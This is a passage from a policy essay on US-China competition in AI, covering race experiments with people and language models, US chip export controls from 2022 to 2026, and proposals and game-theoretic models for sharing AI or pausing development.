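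The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if their rival had just chosen it. The evidence on being ahead or behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. If position made no difference, an association this strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty, or about one time in nine when the analysis left out each player's opening move. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

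The design makes this result hard to interpret. Each Unsafe choice gains half a step over a Safe one, so a player who leads by one step must have chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. The experiment did not assign the gap at random, so it cannot separate the effect of being ahead from the risk-taking habits that put a player there. The results therefore do not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though they are compatible with a weaker effect of that kind.

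### The same race with language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, close to the human average of 56. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Choices varied much more between people than between runs of the same model.

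Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and told some models that the company they played had a cautious or a risk-taking executive. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices by position in the race.

| Model and instruction | In the lead or tied for it | In last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description of the executive | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious executive | 6% | 12% |
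| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description of the executive | 84% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the theory of the desperate laggard predicts, but this pattern reversed when it played a risk-taker. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues warn that the reversal probably has the same cause as in the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe is likely to be in front. The one-sentence description of the executive the model played had a much larger effect than position. Across the models tested with every description, switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

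It is also unclear how well such players understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. This shows that a player can answer questions about the rules and still be unable to follow the game. Qwen was not among the seven models compared with people, so the result may not apply to them.

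### What such games say about governments

A laboratory game can show whether people respond to a particular pressure when other influences are removed. The volunteers tended to copy a rival's risky choices, which suggests that a leader's precautions may influence the laggard's. The failure of the registered predictions counts against the simple idea that states will be careful if the danger is great enough.

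These games provide much less evidence about sharing. Players could not give steps to a rival, so nobody observed what happens when a leader chooses to narrow the gap. The setback also fell only on the winner, whereas in all the models a disaster harms both sides. A laggard in the game could take risks to catch up and lose nothing if it failed, but a government that did the same with a dangerous technology could kill its own citizens.

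A new experiment could easily fix some of these problems by giving one player a head start at random, making a disaster cost both players their earnings, and letting the leader hand over steps. That would test whether people gamble when they are slightly behind and stop when they draw level. It would still not reproduce a decision by a cabinet that has months to argue, must deal with generals and companies that have their own interests, and has far more to lose than £2. The volunteers could also see both scores after every round, while American officials in 1957 did not know who was ahead in missiles.

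## Advanced AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the volunteers in those races, who could not sell a step to a rival, the United States has had to decide whether to sell China the chips that train and run advanced AI models. It began restricting them in 2022. Since then it has let China buy weaker chips, stopped those sales, resumed with stronger chips, and then closed other routes to the same computing power.

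### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

In a speech on 16 September 2022, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change of doctrine (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

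The old approach resembles the Bucy task force's advice on technologies that both sides improve in small steps. Sullivan objected that computing is a "force multiplier" for other technologies. This is close to an argument from compounding returns, since better chips help the leader build the next ones. He also said that the controls imposed on Russia that year had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

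On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and parts for supercomputers. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with slower versions that stayed under the limits. BIS updated the controls a year later, as the National Law Review describes, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the processing performance of Nvidia's H200, but its memory was nearly as fast, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones.

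In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. It relented in July, and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15 per cent of the proceeds. Weeks later no regulation had put this into effect, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" problems went away. It forecast sales of $54 billion for that quarter without China, according to a second article in Fortune (2025), so the H20s would have added about 4 to 9 per cent.

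After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 itself.

### The rules of 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out that promise on 15 January. Until then, BIS's default had been to refuse licences for such chips. It would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's memory speed was below a set limit and its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of calculations per second weighted by their precision, was below 21,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

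The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to control who used the chips remotely. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number it had shipped to American customers. The cap on H200s did not count newer chips, so it could limit China to far less than half of American computing power. If Americans had bought a million H200s and two million newer chips, each three times as powerful, China could buy 500,000 H200s, equal to about 7 per cent of the computing power Americans had bought.

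On 31 May BIS (2026) confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from 2023 but had come into doubt because the AI Diffusion Rule restated it, and the Trump administration had stopped enforcing that rule. The AI Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

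Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 chips, less than a sixth of the number in storage. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not give a reason.

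By then Washington was tightening its rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on shipping chips did not prevent. On the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the administration issued a new rule (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report). The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). About 760 H200s together have that much processing performance.

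None of the changes that Morrison Foerster list withdraws the January policy, so an exporter can apparently still apply to sell H200s.

| Route to American computing power | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above the January limits, shipped to China | BIS presumes refusal |
| H200s and weaker chips, shipped from the United States to China | BIS decides case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and Beijing restricts imports |
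| Advanced chips for a Chinese-owned company elsewhere | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Renting from a data centre abroad | Licence needed above the 12 million TPP threshold; existing providers have 90 days to get one |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |

The combination is a little odd because a leader can cut off a rental at any time, while a chip in a Chinese data centre stays there. But the companies renting out chips were often in third countries, and Washington did not know who their customers were. A licence requirement gives it a way to find out and to cut off the supply. The threshold also allows small rentals, which are enough to run a model for users but far too small to train a leading one.

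### Whether sales slow Chinese chip makers

The case for selling rests mostly on dependence. If Chinese developers build their systems around American chips and software, local rivals such as Huawei get fewer customers and less money for research, and Washington keeps something it can threaten to withhold. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He also told CNBC that Huawei and other Chinese firms were doing well because Nvidia had ceded the market to them (Zafar, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*). Huang had an obvious interest in saying this, but Britain's ban on exporting machines helped Belgian machine makers in much the same way.

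The effect of selling chips to China depends on whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. Suppose Chinese makers can produce 100 units of computing power this year and the United States sells China 50 units a year. Chinese output would grow by 40 per cent a year if the makers sold all of it, but by only 10 per cent if American chips left some of it unsold.

| Computing power that Chinese developers get | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
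|---|---|---|---|
| No American sales | 100 | 196 | 384 |
| American sales, and local makers still sell everything | 150 | 246 | 434 |
| American sales, each unit replacing a local one | 100 | 121 | 146 |

In the last row, the leader earns money and leaves its rival with less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had, whereas in the middle row the leader simply makes the rival stronger.

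Beijing's restrictions are some evidence that replacement is a real danger in China's case, because its stated aim is to reduce dependence on American technology. They also weaken the case for selling, because the United States cannot make China dependent by offering chips that Beijing will not let its companies buy. A government that controls its imports can admit foreign chips when its own makers cannot meet demand and keep them out when they can, so it gets the outcome in the middle row during a shortage and the outcome in the first row otherwise.

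Buyers also become dependent only if they expect the supplier to keep delivering. Chinese companies saw Washington block the H20 in April 2025, release it in July and claim a share of the price in August. A cautious buyer would keep ordering from Huawei whatever the quality of its chips, for the same reason that China kept building its own satellites in the 1990s.

### Computing power as the scarce input

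Opponents of the sales answer that AI developers in China have talented engineers and plenty of data but lack computing power, so every chip they buy narrows the gap. If the computing power behind the best models quadrupled every year and nothing else mattered, a laggard with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be a year behind. Sales that raised that to half would cut the lag to six months.

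The argument is weaker if the lagging state gets the chips anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, that would be about a million chips of the H200's generation, or about ten times the licensed sales estimated above for the last quarter. This is one firm's estimate, but even if the true figure were half as large, licences would have governed only a small part of the chips China received.

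The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly enforcement can move. Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but the rule against this kind of rental came only in November 2026.

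That rule has drawbacks as well. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, about five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the last quarter. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them on chips abroad.

### How far ahead American models are

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed more than it should have if computing power were all that mattered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Measured in percentages, the gap looked small by 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7 per cent, a figure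 from Stanford's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found a larger gap that was closing fast, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent.

| Source | Period | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
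|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | The 12 months before mid-2026 | 10 to 15% on average |
| Stanford AI Index | Published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

These numbers do not form a single series. Stanford's figure is less than a third of Bloomberg's for the following month, presumably because the two use different tests. A percentage gap can also shrink because a test has become too easy. If the leader scores 97 out of 100 and the laggard 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the laggard makes twice as many mistakes. Epoch AI's figure, which is in months, is less affected by this problem. But it too covers only models that outsiders can test, so it understates the American lead if companies keep their best models to themselves.

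The largest Chinese advance of the summer was Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. On the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3 ranked third on an outside index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. American companies have since released newer models.

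Licensed H200s cannot explain much of this progress. The gap in Bloomberg's figures had already fallen to 6 per cent in June, and as late as November the large Chinese buyers had only about 10,000 of the chips each. Rented chips, smuggled chips and better methods may have helped. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a company that installs data centre equipment, mentions data suggesting that the controls had widened the gap in computing power. If so, Chinese developers narrowed the performance gap despite a growing disadvantage in hardware.

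The trend may now be turning. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. This is a forecast, and it is still within the range that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. But the leader's best policy depends on whether the trend is turning. If the lead is shrinking whatever Washington does, old chips lose trading value every month and Washington should sell them soon. If the controls are only now beginning to hurt, selling the chips would undo their effect.

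### Know-how that spreads without chips

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer opens accounts to use a stronger model, sends it many questions, and trains its own model to produce the same replies. The replies are better training material than ordinary text because the stronger model's developer has already paid to find out which ways of answering work. They can also be very cheap. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000.

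Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one, can shorten the time by which a laggard trails the leader without closing the gap. It works best when the copier can see the probability that the stronger model gives to every possible next token, but companies that sell access usually return only the finished text. The copier also does not learn how the original developer trained its model, so it will struggle to go further by the same means.

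The Bucy task force found that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it. AI models are a partial exception, because anyone who uses a model enough can collect the answers needed to train an imitation. Limits on chips do little to prevent this, since imitating answers takes much less computing power than discovering how to produce them. A company can close suspicious accounts or delay its releases, but both measures also drive away honest customers.

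Open-weight models spread know-how more directly. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and adapt it. Nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. An American company that publishes weights for its own reasons also helps Chinese developers, without its government deciding to share anything. Absorptive capacity still matters, since a laggard needs engineers and chips to use the files, but China has plenty of engineers.

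Chinese developers now publish leading open models, including Kimi K3. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. The United States would therefore find it hard to charge anyone a high price for access to last year's models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some unpublished weights, but the November rule removed that control along with most of the rest.

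### Congress and the chip sales

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the chip sales well before the Megaspeed scandal. In 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its annual defence bill. It would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final law that December. The January 2026 rule includes a milder version of this requirement, under which exports must not delay American orders.

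In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that existing controls covered physical exports but left China free to use the same technology through the cloud. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved, by 42 votes to 2, the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual chip licences. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when senators were still pressing for a power to review licences, tracking of exported chips, and measures to make the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on sales to Chinese chip makers.

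In the satellite affair of 1998, Congress imposed the stricter rules on a reluctant president, whereas in 2026 a divided administration moved first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The same week, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. When the rule on remote access appeared, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

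The rule does part of what Lawler's bill was meant to do, without regulating the rental itself. It requires a licence for the chips if the supplier knows who will rent them. Morrison Foerster call some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies that rent out chips may challenge it. The next administration could also abandon it, as a new president's officials did when they stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after four months.

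## Proposals to share frontier AI and the lead at which they would pay

In 2025 and 2026 several writers proposed that the United States share frontier AI with China, meaning the most capable models or the research behind them. This would go much further than selling chips, which lets the United States keep its own models and methods. President Trump has refused. Whether he is right to refuse depends on how far ahead the United States is and whether its lead grows or shrinks on its own.

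### A laboratory with two owners

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the dangers of a race for military AI. The loser could face annihilation, and a state that is falling behind might attack while it still can.

They do not think disarmament would work. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but a state that stops developing AI also gives up medicines, science and economic growth. Unlike missiles, AI models cost almost nothing to copy. The leader could let the laggard catch up at any time by handing over a file, so the two governments could promise to share every new model. But either of them could keep its best model secret and share a worse one.

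Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI money into the new company, which would hire the best researchers from both countries and build up the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. As long as this laboratory was the best in the world, neither government would need to fear that the other had something better.

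That condition is hard to guarantee. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 would have given its international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so any national plant would have been a violation. Goldstein and Salib would let other laboratories continue and rely on the joint laboratory to stay ahead of them. Each government could keep some of its best people at home, or use what its researchers learned in the joint laboratory in a national one. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need large facilities that are hard to hide. This is plausible for large training runs but less convincing for a new method, which a state could discover in a small laboratory and apply on chips it already runs for other purposes.

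Splitting computing power equally would require the leader to give up more than a copy of its model. Suppose the United States had 80 units of computing power for running models and China had 20. An equal split would give China the use of 30 American units, more than a third of the American total. If the United States shared only the model, it could still run four times as many copies as China. A leader would much prefer that, but it would not give China the security that the proposal promises.

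### A truce between near equals

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that a truce makes most sense when the race is close. They compare the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the rival has ten miles to go, but two runners who start together should agree to call off the race.

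They accept that a lead in AI might bring increasing returns. In their example, AI that is 5 per cent better might win a country an extra 5 per cent of world output, and AI that is 10 per cent better an extra 20 per cent. These figures fit a curve on which the gain is proportional to the square of the lead. The first percentage point of lead would then be worth 0.2 per cent of world output, and one more point on top of a ten-point lead 4.2 per cent. A country that is ten points ahead would therefore gain 21 times as much from another point as a country that is level.

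Goldstein and Salib draw the same conclusion and call it rational for a country that is already winning such a race to race harder. Their case for cooperation therefore applies to countries that are nearly equal. In March 2025, however, they doubted that China had caught up, because its best public model was still a generation behind. By their reasoning, the United States should have wanted a joint laboratory only if it expected to lose its lead or was very afraid of coming second.

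### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and one of the plan's six writers was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group's *AI 2040* announcement describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

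Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes a deal designed to work even if both governments cheat as much as they can, because neither trusts the other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies would keep training models up to a shared capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

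The plan also involves sharing on a very large scale. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies could resume training only under "Total Research Transparency", which would require them to publish their algorithms. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three alternatives: publishing redacted research, keeping the algorithms secret, and banning AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Full publication best lets outsiders judge whether a model is safe, but it gives up secrecy. A ban would need only declarations and physical inspections, so neither side would have to show the other its algorithms.

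Under Plan A, the United States would therefore give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips. If the deal collapsed in its third year, the United States could not take the algorithms back, although many would be out of date by then.

China has a clear motive to accept, because an enforced tie is better than losing. America's motive is fear of a race that it cannot slow down alone, and that fear weakens as its lead grows. Astral Codex Ten admits that the scenario assumes a wise and far-sighted America, while other countries follow their interests. The scenario is therefore little evidence that a real American government would find the deal attractive.

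The plan also has a time limit. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors missed 6 per cent, the hidden project would have four times as many chips and would need about half the time, under the common assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

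Even if the two countries were tied in AI, they might not stay level in other ways. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. Plan A would confine the fastest growth to zones that both sides monitor, so a deal that began with chips would end up covering much of the economy.

### Restraint while the lead lasts

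China Books Review's *Before parity*, written the month before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, proposes sharing much less. It urges "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", under which the makers of any new model that crossed an agreed threshold would hold it back while others repaired their defences. China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. At the time, Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company's founder expected Chinese developers to match it within six to twelve months.

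In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could let selected Chinese firms use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit how much the firms used the model. The firms would not receive the model itself, so Washington could end their access at any time. China would keep the repairs, which would make it safer without making it much more dangerous. However, the firms would have to show their code to American engineers and trust them to report every flaw. Pakistani officials had a similar worry about American weapon locks.

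The essay is less convincing about timing. It proposes setting the rules before China catches up, but it also says that, if nuclear history is a guide, credible talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable technology. Both could be true of different rules, since a limit on the most capable models probably depends on parity but a rule about attacks on hospitals or power stations does not.

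### Trump's refusal

Trump took the opposite view on 26 September 2026, two days after meeting Xi at the White House. According to Reuters, he told reporters that China wanted to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He said he would rather not "integrate" the two countries' work because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report).

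Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* makes a related case on political grounds. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, have a substantial lead in computing power, and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but that does not make the argument wrong.

Despite the refusal, the two governments agreed at the same September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, although nobody had settled what would count as one (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 20 November Trump was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear (2026), in *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*). This is consistent with the break-even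 rule, since a state can agree to safety rules without giving away much of its lead.

### Compounding returns against diffusion

The argument for keeping the lead is strongest if the returns to AI compound, with better AI helping researchers build the next generation. But Chinese developers can use AI in their research too, so the lead widens only if American systems help more.

Diffusion has the opposite effect, because a laggard learns from the leader's publications, products and former employees, and has more to learn the further behind it is.

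*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models both forces together. Its capability scale runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI outperforms human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0, and computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and 18 months to reach the top. The laggard starts six months behind. It does some research of its own, and diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap every month.

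The table follows Gan's equations through a race in which neither country pauses.

| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.9 months |

The leader's calendar lead shrinks by about a month while its capability lead grows elevenfold. A government that watched only the calendar lead might think its advantage was disappearing and decide to sell what it could, just as that advantage was becoming very valuable. This result depends on research continuing to speed up, as it does in the model. If progress slowed because experiments took time or data ran out, the capability gap would stop growing and the laggard would close it.

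### How long a halted leader stays ahead

If the leader in the model stops, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, twice its calendar lag. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so the laggard has to finish mostly through its own research.

In a simplified version with constant speeds, let G be the gap, a the laggard's own progress per month, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The catch-up time is then ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the laggard's own research. The calendar lag is G/(a + δG). If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion provides about 80 per cent of the laggard's progress. With the same catch-up time, that share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag. The full model, in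 which research accelerates, gives 81 per cent for the six-month lag.

The 81 per cent is an estimate rather than a measurement, derived from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both of which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The comparison is still useful, because a laggard that depends so heavily on the leader has more to lose if the leader becomes secretive. Halving the diffusion rate would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, would lengthen it to 13.5.

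Publishing algorithms would have the opposite effect. In the simplified version, a policy that doubled the rate of diffusion would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. The United States would then have less time to react if China broke an agreement.

Diffusion matters much less when the two countries have the same computing power. A laggard that starts six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. It makes the same progress faster than the leader did because it has more chips than the leader had at that stage.

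### An agreement that runs out of time

Gan's model covers a joint pause, in which both countries stop improving their AI models and continue only safety research. Each is tempted to advance in secret. Gan assigns invented values to the possible outcomes, and these are the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other never responds | 3.2 |
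| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats and is caught in time falls back to the race, which is worth 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p. Once p reaches about 32 per cent, that is no better than the 2.5 from pausing, so monitoring can be far from perfect and still remove the gain from cheating. But at that level, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of not being caught in time.

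Monitoring also costs money. Both countries gain 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, which at the costs Gan assumes would cover inspections that take 18 months on average to detect cheating. Inspectors would then need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of detecting it. The pause therefore works only while the laggard would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Although the capability gap stays the same, a laggard that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. In month 18.9 it falls below 6.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile even though nobody has cheated.

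| Assumption | Last month in which the pause works |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The laggard must also match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never works |
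| The laggard gets only 41 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The laggard has the leader's computing power | The pause never works |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of disaster under the agreement from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay for more monitoring, and a catch-up time of 5.4 months is then enough. The laggard could do this research itself or get the methods from the leader. In this model, safety methods are the only thing the leader could share that would make the agreement last longer. Sharing chips or algorithms would shorten it by making the two countries more alike.

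This is a problem for Plan A, which would publish the algorithms and then pause for five years. The plan's joint control of chip factories might solve part of the problem by slowing the growth of computing power and making hidden projects easier to find. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, and such a deal would need much cheaper inspections than those in Gan's main example.

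The dates deserve little confidence. When Gan replaced the invented risks with those of the scenario behind the model, where a race brings an 80 per cent chance of disaster, the pause worked only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to cheating, so the laggard could cheat without a response. The game also treats losing the lead during the pause as a defeat, but in the same model a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the laggard cheated would still reach the top of the scale first, because its research is much faster.

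A joint pause also reduces the danger only if the laggard's later research is safe. Gan puts the chance of a global disaster after a 24-month pause at 7 per cent if the first country to reach the top of the scale can protect everyone, and at 79 per cent if the laggard must still do its own dangerous research to get there. In the second case, even a leader that gets there first has a strong interest in the laggard's safety methods.

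### Leads that nobody can see

Gan assumes both countries know how far apart they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines what happens when they do not. It models two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced AI gets ahead of that knowledge.

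Suppose that two equally advanced companies would increase their profits by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and that safety advances at half their top speed. If they go only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If the annual risk of disaster from racing is constant, both are better off going slowly once it exceeds about 10 per cent. Even then they may not slow down, because each could gain by speeding up alone. They race when the risk is low and may do either when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing is no longer stable.

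Fudenberg and Koh then let each company keep its newest AI private for a fixed time before releasing it. Like slow detection of cheating, this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Hidden leads also weaken the case for a joint laboratory, because neither government could be sure that the laboratory was the best.

### When a leader would stop by itself

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, examines when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses can still win, with no risk of causing a disaster, but it loses 0.15 of capability relative to one that races. C is the harm from a disaster divided by the value of winning safely, so if C is 3, a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

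Their formulas give the following results if the winner takes everything and a small advantage usually decides the race.

| Capability gap | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
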